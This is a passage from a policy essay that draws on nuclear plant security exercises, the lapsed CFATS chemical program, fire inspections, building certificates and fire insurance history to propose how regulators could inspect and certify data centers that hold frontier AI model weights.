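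The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who had led the testing team, called this a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the proposal became politically impossible, and in 2005 Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to run the exercises. By Lyman's count, about 5 to 10 percent of plants have failed each year since.

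In April 2026 the commissioners revived the industry's idea. They decided that after the cycle ending in 2028, each plant will run a single exercise and the NRC will only observe. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), a memo from the NRC's secretary, plants will have a larger part in writing the scenarios before then, and the NRC will describe the outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* argues that the wider set of changes preserves the goals of security inspection with about half the resources, and that inspectors should judge a plant's security as a whole instead of going through a list of requirements.

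The NRC has a reasonable case for spending less on plants that nearly always pass. But the passes count as evidence because the NRC chose the attack. A plant that picks the attackers has a motive to pick ones it can beat, and the Grenfell inquiry showed the danger of giving a manufacturer too much influence over a test. The commissioners told staff to step up oversight if they see performance decline, but staff will find a decline harder to see once the plants run the exercises.

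Lyman also criticizes the stated threat. The NRC raised the assumed number of attackers after 2001, over the industry's objections to the cost, but never required plants to defend against attacks by jets or drones. Lyman says a newly proposed rule would stop counting some deliberate meltdowns as sabotage if the expected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. An AI regulator would also be tempted to let more sites pass without making any of them safer, by assuming a weaker thief or narrowing the definition of a usable copy.

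The precedent is weakest on computer security, which matters most for weights. The mock attackers assault the plant physically. For computers, the rule requires "high assurance" that systems are adequately protected, and inspectors judge whether a plant has achieved it. In 2025, cybersecurity accounted for 26 of the 285 inspection procedures the NRC completed but 41 of the 61 security findings at nuclear plants. Nearly all the findings were of very low significance, and the NRC expects fewer as the plants gain experience. In June 2026, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) made nine recommendations to make cybersecurity inspections more effective, consistent and efficient. The commissioners had already decided to hold these inspections every three years instead of every two.

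### Chemical plants under CFATS

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) relied on approved plans rather than mock attacks. The Department of Homeland Security started the program in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. It set 18 standards, each of which specified a result and let the plant decide how to achieve it. The standard on theft required plants to "deter theft or diversion of potentially dangerous chemicals", which is about as vague as New Zealand's requirement of "adequate time" to escape.

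GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes how a plant got its plan approved:

1. A company that acquired more than a set quantity of any of some 300 chemicals had 60 days to report it.
2. The department decided whether the plant was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers.
3. The plant had 120 days to submit an assessment of its weaknesses and a security plan.
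4. Analysts reviewed the plan, and inspectors then visited to compare it with the site and help the plant revise it.
5. The department approved the plan, which the plant then had to carry out. Inspectors generally returned within 12 to 18 months.

The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, barred the department from rejecting a plan "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure". An inspector who thought a plant needed a fence therefore had to show that the plan failed to meet a standard without one. This protected plants from pointless demands, but it made every dispute about what "deter" required.

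In practice, plants and inspectors looked to the department's guidance, dated May 2009, to decide what was good enough. When the GAO examined the program in 2020, it covered about 3,300 plants. The department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years and had no routine process for reviewing it. The examples used to interpret the 18 standards had gone out of date, though the standards themselves may not have. This weakens a common defense of performance standards, which is that they don't go out of date as lists of equipment do.

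The GAO had also recommended in 2018 that the department measure how much the program reduced plants' vulnerability. The department had still not done this by April 2020, so it could say how many plants had carried out their plans but not how much harder those plants had become to attack.

Critics disagreed about whether the program required too little or too much. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks* quotes Brian Harrell, a former official at the department, as saying that "the chemical sector loves this regulation because the standards never mature". The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports concerns in Congress about the program's cost, effectiveness and overlap with other rules, and quotes Senator Rand Paul calling it a burden.

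The program's legal authority ran out on July 28, 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill. CISA can no longer inspect plants or make them follow their approved plans, according to its *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources*.

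When CFATS lapsed, plants also lost the government's checks of their staff against its terrorist watchlist. They could not replace these checks themselves, because private companies have no access to the watchlist. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, found that losing the checks was the biggest problem plants had faced since the lapse. The number of CISA staff working on the chemical sector also fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. If AI developers come to rely on government checks too, a law with an expiry date would be a poor basis for those checks.

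### Four ways to write a security requirement

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, compares seven American security programs, including CFATS and the nuclear rules. It sorts their requirements into four types.

| Type | What it requires | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Specified measures | Rules for contractors who handle classified information | Companies may tick boxes without thinking about security |
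| Outcome-based | A stated result | The 18 CFATS standards | Reviewers have to judge what is sufficient |
| Risk-informed | Measures that match each organization's own risks | Risk assessments under the health privacy law HIPAA | Small organizations struggle to assess their risks |
| Hybrid | A mixture | CFATS as a whole, which applied only above set quantities of chemicals | Depends on the mixture |

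One of their examples shows why a regulator might avoid prescriptive rules. Requiring a fence at every site with dangerous chemicals makes sense for a factory, but a university laboratory would have to fence part of an open campus, when better locks on one building would do more good. But a security manager told them that the detailed rules for classified work were easier to understand and follow.

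The payment card industry's standard is a useful compromise. It is prescriptive, but a company that can't follow a requirement may substitute another measure if it shows that the substitute achieves the same objective. American building codes have almost the same provision in their clause on alternative materials and methods.

The strictest AI regime that Mitch and colleagues outline uses hybrid requirements. Developers would register their models, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan for approval, and the government would itself try to break in. However, Mitch and colleagues could not establish which type of requirement produces the best security, because little data on this is public. The choice for AI therefore depends mostly on how well each type suits the attacker in question.

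### Which approach suits SL3

There is a good case for a prescriptive standard at SL3, because RAND's experts mostly agreed about which measures would work. A small developer could follow a list of required measures without hiring a team to design its security from scratch, and an assessor could check compliance the way a building inspector checks a two-hour fire-rated wall.

An equally good argument for an outcome-based standard at this level is that someone can test it. A developer that spends $100 million training a model can afford to hire a red team (testers who attack a system as a real adversary would) with the same resources as RAND's SL3 attacker, which are ten people and a $1 million budget. The test would cover the whole site, including the connections between products that a laboratory rates only individually. It would also use current attack methods, whereas a list reflects the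 ones its authors knew about.

Risk-informed requirements help with the earlier decision of whether a model needs SL3 at all. Guarding an outdated model as carefully as the latest one wastes money that could protect the latest one better.

These arguments are fairly easy to reconcile. A regulator could require the list and use red teams to check whether it works. If testers kept getting into sites that followed every item, the committee would learn that the list needed changing without waiting for a real theft. The developer should not choose the testers, for the reasons Orrik gave.

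### Which approach suits SL5

The argument for prescriptive rules at SL5 is almost the opposite of the one at SL3. The experts disagreed about what would work, but an assessor can at least confirm that a wall has shielding or that a chip blocks the server from reading the chip's memory. A builder also needs definite instructions years before anyone can test the finished site. If the authorities wait for proof that a design would stop a top-priority state operation, they may never approve anything.

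Supporters of an outcome-based standard can reply that a detailed list would make guesses look like knowledge. SL5 sites will be few and unusual, so experts could review each one individually. A state attacker can also study a published list for gaps. The time criterion is especially useful against such an attacker, because a physical limit on outgoing data slows a skilled thief as much as an unskilled one. This holds only while the device enforcing the limit works and every route out passes through it, so the assessor still has to check both.

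Under a risk-informed approach, intelligence agencies could advise a developer when to move up to SL5, since they may know things the developer doesn't, such as which models a foreign state is trying hardest to steal. This fits the task force's aim of sites that can switch to SL5 within six months. But the warning may come too late, or the agencies may be unwilling to share it.

### Whether any test could prove SL5

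A full test would need a team as capable as RAND's SL5 attacker, which has 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Only a few governments could supply such a team, and they might not want to reveal their best methods to a private company. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government testers. These testers come closer to the SL5 attacker than any private firm does, but a normal test would still be far smaller than a real SL5 operation.

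Even a perfect test team could not show at an affordable cost that a site meets SL5, though it could show that a site fails. If ten independent attacks all fail, the true chance that an attack succeeds could still be as high as 26 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 1 percent would take about 300 failed attacks in a row, which would cost up to $300 million at RAND's budget for SL3 and up to $300 billion at its budget for SL5. The site would also have to stay the same throughout, and the testers would have to be as good as the real thieves.

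Testers can still learn a lot by starting with part of the attack already done. The operator could give them the full design and an employee's access, let them assume that one defense has failed, and see whether the remaining defenses hold. This makes up for some of the skill and time a state would need to get that far. It also checks RAND's requirement of eight independent layers at SL5, since the testers can assume that a different layer has failed each time. The laboratory that let its testers study an ATM's lock from the inside did much the same thing.

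The certificate should then describe the test instead of just giving the rating "SL5". It might state that testers who knew the design and had help from one corrupt employee tried 20 times to remove a 500-gigabyte file and failed each time. A government deciding whether to trust the site could compare that with what it knows about its own spies.

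## Permits, inspectors and enforcement

A city can keep a finished hotel closed until an official is satisfied that it complies with the fire code. Even an owner who thinks walls that can resist fire for two hours are a waste of money will usually build them, because a hotel without a certificate of occupancy can't take guests. In the United States, no official has the job of checking a data center's security before a developer loads model weights into it.

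### From drawings to opening day

The city can first reject a project when it reviews the drawings, and starting work without a permit is illegal. According to Coffman's *Code Enforcement*, reviewers pay special attention to exits, alarms, sprinklers and hazardous materials. Changes cost the least at this stage, because moving a staircase only requires redrawing it.

One important inspection comes just before workers close the walls and ceilings. A builder who closes a wall before this inspection may have to open it again. If the work departs from the approved drawings, the department can order it to stop.

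After the final tests, the department issues a certificate of occupancy, which states how the owner may use the building and often how many people it may hold. A temporary certificate can allow the owner to open the lower floors while work continues above. An owner who later turns offices into a nightclub needs a new certificate, because a dark, crowded room needs different exits.

After a building opens, the fire department can inspect it on a schedule, after a complaint, or when someone asks to do dangerous work there. Departments also inspect in response to disasters elsewhere. Many checked their local nightclubs after a fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island killed 100 people in 2003. If an owner refuses entry, the inspector can ask a court for an administrative warrant, which is generally easier to get than a criminal search warrant.

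NFPA Journal (2022) describes a tool for assessing a community's fire safety, including whether officials can enter private property, issue fines and close premises that threaten lives. Closure is the strongest power, but officials often have milder options. If a hotel's sprinklers fail, for example, the owner may be able to keep it open by paying people to patrol for fire until the sprinklers are repaired.

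Officials can use their veto most easily before a building opens. Closing a working hotel forces guests out and puts staff out of work, and the owner will complain to the mayor. Coffman warns that such complaints can get an inspector fired or lead a fire chief to cut back enforcement.

### The 1978 study of inspections and fire rates

The best-known evidence that inspections prevent fires comes from research by NFPA and the Urban Institute, a think tank, in 1977 and 1978, which the Portland City Auditor's *Commercial Building Fire Inspections* (2000) summarizes. The researchers chose 11 cities with different inspection practices to study closely. (Coffman gives the sample as 17 cities and one county, which may include places they studied in less depth.) Three of the 11 had reported inspecting most properties twice a year, and the other eight once a year.

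The researchers checked these claims by identifying buildings that had burned and counting the months since each one's last inspection. Many cities inspected less often than they had reported. Among the nine cities for which the researchers could calculate real inspection frequencies, those that did not inspect most public buildings every year had fire rates a third to a half higher than those that did. Their rates of fires causing at least $5,000 in damage were more than twice as high.

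In one study, cities with annual inspections had roughly 25 to 33 percent fewer fires than the others. Removing hazards can't explain the whole difference, because only 4 to 8 percent of building fires came from visible hazards that an inspector would probably have removed. Carelessness and electrical or mechanical failures caused 40 to 60 percent. The researchers suggested that frequent visits made owners and staff more careful.

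They may be right, but a comparison of nine cities can't rule out other explanations. Nobody assigned the cities to inspect more or less often, so a city that inspects every building each year may also have newer buildings or a better fire department. Coffman's summary also goes too far when it contrasts places with and without code enforcement, because the study compared cities with more and less complete inspection.

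Portland, Oregon, cited the study when it expanded its inspection program in 1998. Inspections rose from about 6,500 to 21,000 a year within two years, although the earlier figure is uncertain because the city's records were unreliable. Commercial building fires went from 276 in the year before the expanded program to 271 in its first year and an estimated 289 in its second. The auditor thought it was too early to judge the program, and fires had been falling for years before it began. Business groups fought the inspection fees, and the fire bureau gave up its plan to visit every building annually.

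The study also found that cities did better at reaching all their buildings when inspectors worked street by street rather than from a list. A building left off a list can go uninspected for decades. In 2016, a fire killed 36 people at the Ghost Ship, a warehouse in Oakland, California, where artists lived and held events. NFPA Journal (2018) cites newspaper reports that nobody had inspected the warehouse for 30 years and that the fire department's inspection database didn't include it, even though a fire station was a block away. A security inspector who relies on a developer's list of servers could miss a forgotten copy of the weights in the same way.

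If inspections work mainly by making people careful, they should help with security lapses such as employees propping doors open or postponing updates, but they won't make thieves less determined.

### Crans-Montana: the inspections that didn't happen

Early on January 1, 2026, a fire at Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, killed 41 people. Sparklers on champagne bottles had apparently set fire to foam on the basement ceiling. Within days, the municipality acknowledged that it had done no periodic inspections of the bar since 2019, although the rules required one every year.

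The problems seem to have begun much earlier. *Crans-Montana* (Michoud, 2026) reports that nobody made a full safety check before the bar opened in 2015. Questioning of a municipal safety officer centered on gaps in later checks, especially of the basement. In October, *6 Versäumisse der Behörden vor der Brandkatastrophe in Crans-Montana* (Lynch, 2026) listed six failings by the authorities, based on new investigation files.

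By July 2026 prosecutors were investigating 15 people, according to La Télé's *Crans-Montana : 15e inculpation confirmée liée au Constellation* (2026). They included a former local politician who chaired the fire commission in 2015, when the bar's new managers carried out major building work. All 15 are accused of causing death, injury and fire by negligence, but a court has yet to rule on the allegations. Officials who skip an inspection can therefore face criminal investigation, but the threat of prosecution doesn't help if the municipality has too few inspectors.

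### Grenfell Tower: the surveyor who approved the cladding

An official reviewed the work at Grenfell Tower under "building control", the British system for approving plans and inspecting construction. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* finds that the need for building control approval should have ensured that someone corrected any errors in the design or materials before work started, but that it did not.

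Kensington and Chelsea Council's surveyor approved Grenfell Tower's cladding and insulation without reading their specifications in full. Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector fell below the standards of a competent surveyor* reports that he admitted he may have "just looked at the first page" of the cladding certificate. Reading further might have led him to ask which panels the certificate covered, though it would not have revealed the fire test that Arconic had withheld. In *The Council's response to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry*, the council accepts the inquiry's findings, including "a lack of professional competence in critical functions like building control".

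England has since strengthened the veto for tall residential buildings. A national regulator must approve the design before construction starts and the finished building before residents move in. The new system started with too few experts, and in 2025 design approvals that should have taken 12 weeks often took more than 30.

### Wang Fuk Court: the netting at the bottom

On November 26, 2025, fire spread through seven of the eight towers at Wang Fuk Court, a housing estate in Hong Kong, and killed 168 people. Contractors renovating the towers had wrapped them in bamboo scaffolding and plastic netting and covered windows with polystyrene boards, which burn fiercely.

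Hong Kong's Labour Department had inspected the site 16 times since July 2024, most recently six days before the fire, and had given the contractor written warnings about fire safety. When residents complained about the netting in 2024, the department checked its certificate and told them the fire risk was relatively low.

After the fire, investigators took 20 samples of the netting, and 7 failed the flammability standard. Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission said the contractors had bought 2,300 rolls of cheap, substandard netting after a typhoon damaged the original. They later bought 115 rolls that met the standard and, according to officials, hung them at the foot of the scaffolding, where inspectors would take samples. The government appointed a judge-led committee to investigate the fire and the official supervision of the work.

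Random sampling would probably have exposed the trick. If 35 percent of the netting was substandard, as in the investigators' samples, five pieces taken from random places would have included at least one bad piece about 88 percent of the time. Taking samples from high up is slower and more dangerous, which is presumably why the contractors expected inspectors to stay near the ground.

This is the fire case closest to the theft of model weights, because someone studied the inspection and prepared for it. A data center operator could do the same by showing an auditor a few well-configured servers. The auditor should choose the machines at random on the day of the visit, including those that are inconvenient to inspect.

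### Fire marshals and the locked door

Fire officials already have legal access to data centers. In Goodyear, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix with at least 30 data centers finished or under way, the fire marshal's office reviews their designs, issues permits and oversees inspections. NFPA's *The Data Center Boom* (2026), a podcast episode with the marshal, describes the job as a tug-of-war over safety with some of the world's richest companies.

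The 2024 International Building Code defines data centers but doesn't assign them to a class of building, so the local official has to decide whether each one most resembles an office, a factory or a warehouse (McOsker 2026, *Data Centers, the I‑Codes and a New Data Center Guideline*). That decision affects how large the building can be, how far people may have to walk to an exit, and when it needs sprinklers. A pending proposal would put data centers in a factory class. The International Code Council is also preparing a guideline that should cover physical security as well as fire.

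Security and fire safety conflict most directly at the exits. In a 2024 post on the door-hardware blog iDigHardware, Kuhn writes that data center owners want to stop people from leaving with equipment and to separate one part of the building from another. But officials usually treat a data center as an office building, or as part office and part warehouse, so the owner can't lock anyone in. The owner may fit an exit alarm or a lock that delays a person once for 15 seconds. Pushing on a door with such a lock sets off an alarm and starts the countdown. A fire alarm or power failure releases the lock immediately.

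Some owners want exit doors that stay locked until a guard releases them, which the codes allow only in certain health care units. Others want interlocking doors like those in the SL5 Standard. Kuhn expected the 2027 codes to address interlocking doors. Until then, local officials decide whether to allow exceptions, and some do.

A common compromise is a door that, during a fire alarm, opens freely from the inside but stays locked from the outside. Interlocking doors can work the same way if both let people out. One reader with experience of data centers still objected to Kuhn's request for special rules, because some server rooms put out fires by flooding the space with gas, and anyone inside has to leave quickly.

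An employee could abuse free exit by setting off the alarm and walking out with a drive. The operator can reduce this risk without trapping anyone. American codes can allow people to escape into a fenced yard instead of the street if the yard is at least 50 feet from the building and has at least 5 square feet per person, or 1,000 square feet for a site with 200 staff. Guards could search people there before they leave. The racks can stay locked, since this doesn't block anyone's escape, and the alarm could automatically cut off outgoing data.

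### Who could inspect for theft

Fire marshals could check some physical measures, such as fences and locks, but few could judge whether a chip isolates its memory. Three other kinds of inspectors are more plausible.

Government accreditors already approve secure rooms for classified intelligence. An accrediting official reviews the design and a construction security plan before building starts, then approves the finished room before anyone brings secrets into it. These steps closely resemble a building permit and a certificate of occupancy. Accreditors can also use classified information about how foreign spies operate. Their methods would need adapting, though, because a hall with thousands of networked chips differs greatly from a room with desks and safes.

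Accredited private assessors are easier to hire in large numbers. FedRAMP uses them to assess cloud services, and the Illinois law will require large AI developers to use independent auditors. Private assessors have the same weakness as the certifiers in the Grenfell case if the company they assess chooses and pays them. A regulator could instead assign assessors and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into.

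Resident inspectors work inside the organization they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations them at nuclear plants and limits how long each may stay at one plant, so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. Resident inspectors see what happens between formal inspections, including the shortcuts people take.

### RAND's findings on verification

Mitch and colleagues found that companies were less likely to comply fully without independent checks. The Defense Department at first let contractors declare their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. A 2019 audit found that the sampled contractors did not consistently have basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win certain contracts.

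But independent checks need enough staff. FedRAMP took so long to approve cloud services that some agencies used uncertified ones. The health privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million organizations. The office that enforces it lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had only 60, although complaints and data breaches had risen substantially.

Automated checks can't replace inspectors if they miss too much. The payment card industry uses scanning software to look for weaknesses in the networks of companies that handle card data. When researchers tested the scanners, some did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses could still obtain certificates. Wrongly issuing a certificate is worse than delaying one because it gives customers false confidence.

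AI would be easier to inspect than health care because few sites hold frontier models. Sixty investigators were far too few for a million health organizations, but the same number could provide three resident examiners for each of 20 data centers. The hard part would be finding 60 people who understand AI clusters, can pass government vetting and would accept a government salary when the companies they inspect would pay them much more. A regulator might borrow specialists for a few years, but would have to stop them from approving a site and then going to work for its owner.

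### The 2026 proposals for auditors and examiners

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have outside audits twice a year. Labor unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours. The most contested part was a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, so the reaction is weak evidence of how much support the audits have.

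The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place teams of federal examiners inside the leading AI companies. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether each model's safeguards matched its risk and protected it from theft and misuse. The proposal cites the supervision of banks and nuclear plants as precedents. It limits the examiners to national security and keeps them out of business decisions and content moderation.

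Examiners can find a problem without getting anyone to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen much of what was wrong but didn't make the bank change quickly enough. Examiners at an AI company would need the power to restrict a system themselves, or a superior who would do it within hours.

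Another objection, raised by Mitch and colleagues, is that strict rules could slow American developers and give foreign competitors an advantage. Resident examiners might be less disruptive than large audit teams that arrive twice a year and have to relearn the system each time. But companies would reasonably worry about what a permanent government team might learn about their research and whom it might tell.

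### Inspectors as a route for theft

A security inspector learns which defenses are weak and may have access that a spy would pay for, whereas a fire inspector who knows where a hotel's sprinklers are poses little danger to it. If one team inspects every leading AI developer, a spy who recruits a single member could put all of those developers at risk.

The inspectors' records are also a target. In January 2024 an intruder broke into an online system where CISA kept information about chemical plants. The system may have contained the security plans and vulnerability assessments that the government required from the plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied the data, but had to warn the plants that it was possible.

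A developer can limit what it gives inspectors without weakening the inspection much. Inspectors could read detailed plans on a computer at the site and take away only their conclusions. They don't need a copy of the weights to test the doors, the network or the limit on outgoing data. When a test requires access to the weights, the two-person rule should apply to inspectors as it does to staff. The regulator could keep each company's findings in a separate system and give few people access to more than one.

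These limits make it hard for an examiner, who has no copies, to compare today's configuration with last year's. The developer could keep the old records sealed while the regulator holds a digital fingerprint of them. If anyone altered a record, the fingerprint would no longer match.

### Approval of a system that changes every week

A hotel's stairs stay the same between inspections, but a data center's software may change several times a week. If audits happen twice a year, a site that updates its management software weekly would go through about 26 versions between audits. Requiring approval for each version would delay security fixes, as happens with certified encryption equipment.

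Fire codes already separate changes by their importance. A hotel can repaint a corridor freely but needs a permit to move a fire wall. A security certificate could do the same:

- The operator could make routine changes, such as replacing a failed server with an identical one, and record them.
- Urgent security patches could go in immediately, with an examiner reviewing them within a few days.
- Changes to the outgoing data limit, the chips' memory isolation or the rules about who can reach the weights would need approval beforehand.

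Software could compare the running system with the approved configuration every hour and report differences to the examiner. An intruder might tamper with this software too, so the examiner should occasionally check a randomly chosen machine by hand. The payment card scanners are a reason not to rely on one tool.

The operator also needs a rule for when protections fail. If the device that limits outgoing data breaks, the site should switch to a safe state, just as a hotel with broken sprinklers posts a fire patrol. A research cluster might cut all outside connections. A public service can't do that without turning customers away, so it would need a spare device.

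### A certificate before weights are loaded

A certificate for weight security could follow the hotel's sequence fairly closely. The table shows what each stage might involve.

| Stage | Hotel | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Exits, fire walls and sprinklers | Shielding, guard posts and every route by which data can leave |
| Inspection before walls close | Seals around pipes | Joints in the shielding and hidden cables |
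| Final tests | Alarms and sprinklers | Random chip samples, mock attacks and attempts to remove a harmless file |
| Certificate | Permitted use and number of people | Permitted models, assumed attacker and limit on outgoing data |
| Later visits | Clear exits and working alarms | Unannounced tests and a review of changes |
| Closure | Guests leave | Operator removes the weights or destroys their keys |

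The certificate should name the models it covers because a more valuable model may attract a stronger attacker. A site approved at SL3 would need another review before it held a model that required SL4, much as an office needs a new certificate before it becomes a nightclub. A smaller version of an approved model might also need review, because an attacker could copy it off the site in less time.

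Developers create many weights inside the data center instead of bringing them in, so the rule can't apply only to loading weights. For training, the certificate should come before the new model is worth stealing. A regulator could set the deadline by the total computation used in training, for example at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. A company could then test its machines with small training runs while the final inspections continued.

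A law could forbid the use of an uncertified site and penalize companies that ignored the ban. It could also require the weights to arrive encrypted, so that the site could unlock them only with approval from both the developer and the certifier. A thief who stole only the certifier's part of the key could not unlock the weights. However, this arrangement would let the certifier block a commercial service, and a fault in the certifier's systems could stop the service from restarting. Cities regulate hotels without holding their keys, so the legal ban might be enough for companies that intend to comply.

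Under the model regime in Mitch and colleagues' report, a company would get about 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days to fix a moderate one. If it didn't, fines for critical violations could start at $10 million and rise by $5 million a day, and the regulator could halt training or deployment. The report suggests capping total fines at around 2 percent of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that cap is $10 million, so the daily fines would add nothing and the power to halt operations would matter more.

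Shutting down an AI data center would be expensive. If a $10 billion cluster lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $5.5 million of its value, before counting lost customers. An official will hesitate to impose that cost because of a theoretical weakness, especially when the company has good lawyers to contest the order. But if the regulator waits for proof of a theft, it will be too late to prevent it. The regulator needs smaller steps that it can take quickly, such as lowering the limit on outgoing data, suspending some employees' access, or moving the model weights to another certified site while the operator makes repairs.

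## Insurance and records of losses

A fire inspector can close an unsafe hotel, while an insurer can only charge its owner a higher premium. But the owner pays that premium every year and can lower it by fixing hazards.

American insurers funded laboratories and a model code because they had to pay for fire damage. Around 1916 the United States had about 1,500 fires a day, enough for insurers to compare buildings with and without a given safeguard. The historian Baranoff describes how some of the local boards that set insurance rates in the 1880s used a schedule that raised an owner's premium for defects such as missing fire doors and lowered it for improvements. The owner could then compare the price of a fire door with the extra premium charged each year for not having one.

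### The factory mutuals of New England

The insurers that did most to prevent fires were mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders and return to them the money saved on losses. Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Providence, Rhode Island, founded the first factory mutual in 1835 after his insurer refused him a discount for making his mill safer. Atkinson (1900), the president of a factory mutual, wrote in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* that the companies' main motive was prevention and that paying losses was incidental. The factory mutuals together insured about $1 billion of property at the time.

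A chapter in *Yale Readings in Insurance* (1909) describes how mutual insurers investigated mill fires. After several mill roofs had burned, someone looked behind the boards in the surviving half of one roof and found rats' nests made of oily waste, which can catch fire by itself. The insurers had such boards removed.

Other fires started at overheated bearings. One lubricating oil lost 24 percent to evaporation in ten hours at 140 degrees, a temperature that heavy bearings often reached. The insurer tabulated oil use at nearly a hundred mills, removed the mills' names, and sent each mill the table with a key to its own line. Mills doing similar work paid from 29 cents to $1.05 a gallon. The insurer also threatened to warn its members publicly against the dangerous oils, and the makers changed their methods. Serious fires from hot bearings became very rare. Several mills saved more on oil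 in two years than they had spent on insurance.

The mutuals estimated that sprinklers cost about 3 cents per square foot of floor, or 1 percent of the property's value, which would be $3,000 for a mill worth $300,000. If sprinklers cut the annual premium by a quarter of a percent of the mill's value (an illustrative figure), the owner would save $750 a year and recover the cost in four years.

Paper mills give the clearest before-and-after comparison. Their losses had been far above average, partly because of the long hollow roofs over their machines. The mutuals charged them higher rates while owners corrected the faults, and set up a separate company with mill owners as directors. The chapter's author, who helped run one of the older mutuals, reports that it then went ten years without a paper-mill loss above $5,000.

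These are an insurer's own claims. The mutuals also chose their members, so part of their good record came from excluding risky buildings. For example, they dropped one large mill with dangerous upper floors, and its worst building burned soon afterwards.

### Grading whole cities

A mill owner can install sprinklers but can't enlarge the city's water mains. After the Baltimore fire, engineers from the National Board of Fire Underwriters inspected 55 cities, and in 1916 the Board turned this kind of inspection into a grading schedule. Each city received points for deficiencies in its water supply, fire department, alarms and building laws, and the total put it in one of ten classes.

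The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which took over the job, still uses ten classes. A community can now earn up to 50 points for its fire department, 40 for its water supply, 10 for emergency communications and 5.5 for prevention work. Many insurers use the class when they set premiums for homes and businesses.

A poor grade could raise premiums across a town. In Rochester, New York, insurers could send every property owner a pink slip announcing a temporary increase, often of 25 to 33 percent. Voters would then complain to a council that had ignored its fire chief's requests for years.

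### When insurers didn't care

Outside the mutuals, many insurers accepted high fire losses as long as premiums covered them. *Conflagration in Baltimore* (Rhodes, 2015) quotes the sociologist Marc Schneiberg as saying that the companies "really didn't care if they had high average losses". In 1904, insurers seldom charged lower rates for fire-resistant construction. One critic complained in 1916 that insurance had removed the owner's motive to prevent fires, a problem economists now call moral hazard.

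New insurers could enter the market cheaply, and competition drove premiums too low to cover the rare fire that destroyed a whole district. A fire in New York in 1835 bankrupted 23 of the 26 local fire insurers. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 companies, and policyholders there recovered only about 40 percent of what they were owed.

Local agents responded by forming cartels that fixed prices. The higher rates let insurers build reserves, so they paid about 90 percent of claims after the Baltimore fire. The cartels also pooled the inspection records that a rating schedule needs. But an insurer that can raise prices after a fire has less reason to prevent the next one.

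By 1906, 19 states had passed laws against price-fixing. The laws had limited effect because insurers set up private bureaus that published "advisory" rates instead. Large rate increases after the fires in Baltimore and San Francisco provoked a stronger reaction, and Kansas began to regulate rates in 1909. The following year, a committee of New York's legislature proposed that insurers could go on setting rates together as long as the rates reflected the documented features of each building. More than 20 states had accepted such arrangements by 1920. Insurers had held the data and borne the losses for decades, but most rewarded owners for safer buildings only after pressure from angry customers, competition from the factory mutuals and changes in the law.

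Some owners also learned to please the insurer without making their buildings safer. The Yale collection describes hose makers who advised mills to hang up cheap, often worthless hose "to satisfy the insurance inspectors".

### What fire records show about codes

American fire departments still fill in a report after a fire, recording where it started, what burned, and whether alarms and sprinklers worked. NFPA also surveys departments to estimate national totals. For 2023 it estimated 1.39 million fires and 3,670 civilian deaths, compared with about 3 million fires and 6,500 deaths in 1980. The population grew by almost half over that period, so deaths per person fell by about 60 percent.

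Crawford and Goh report a 54 percent fall in home fires over the same period and credit much of it to better codes, materials and safety standards. But several other things changed too. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about a third in 1980 to about a ninth in 2023. Between 2004 and 2011, states also began to require cigarettes that tend to go out when nobody is puffing on them. Home heating fires fell from roughly 200,000 a year in the early 1980s to around 50,000, as fewer people relied on wood stoves and portable heaters and the heaters improved. Smoke alarms, which were rare in the mid-1970s, spread to nearly every home. Codes account for some of that spread, but many families simply bought an alarm for a few dollars.

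Timing also suggests that building codes explain only part of the decline. New homes add little more than 1 percent to the housing stock each year, so a rule for new construction takes decades to reach most people. Installing a smoke alarm or quitting smoking makes even an old house safer immediately.

Home fires have also not become less deadly once they start. NFPA's figures show about 7 deaths per 1,000 reported home fires in 1980 and almost 9 in 2023. If codes had mainly made burning homes easier to survive, this rate should have dropped. However, smoke alarms let people put out many small fires without calling anyone, so the fires that do get reported may be worse ones. Modern furniture also burns faster.

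The case for codes is stronger for disasters in public buildings. No American school fire has killed ten or more people since the Chicago school fire of 1958, after which many schools improved their exits, alarms and drills. The decline in smoking can't explain much of this improvement.

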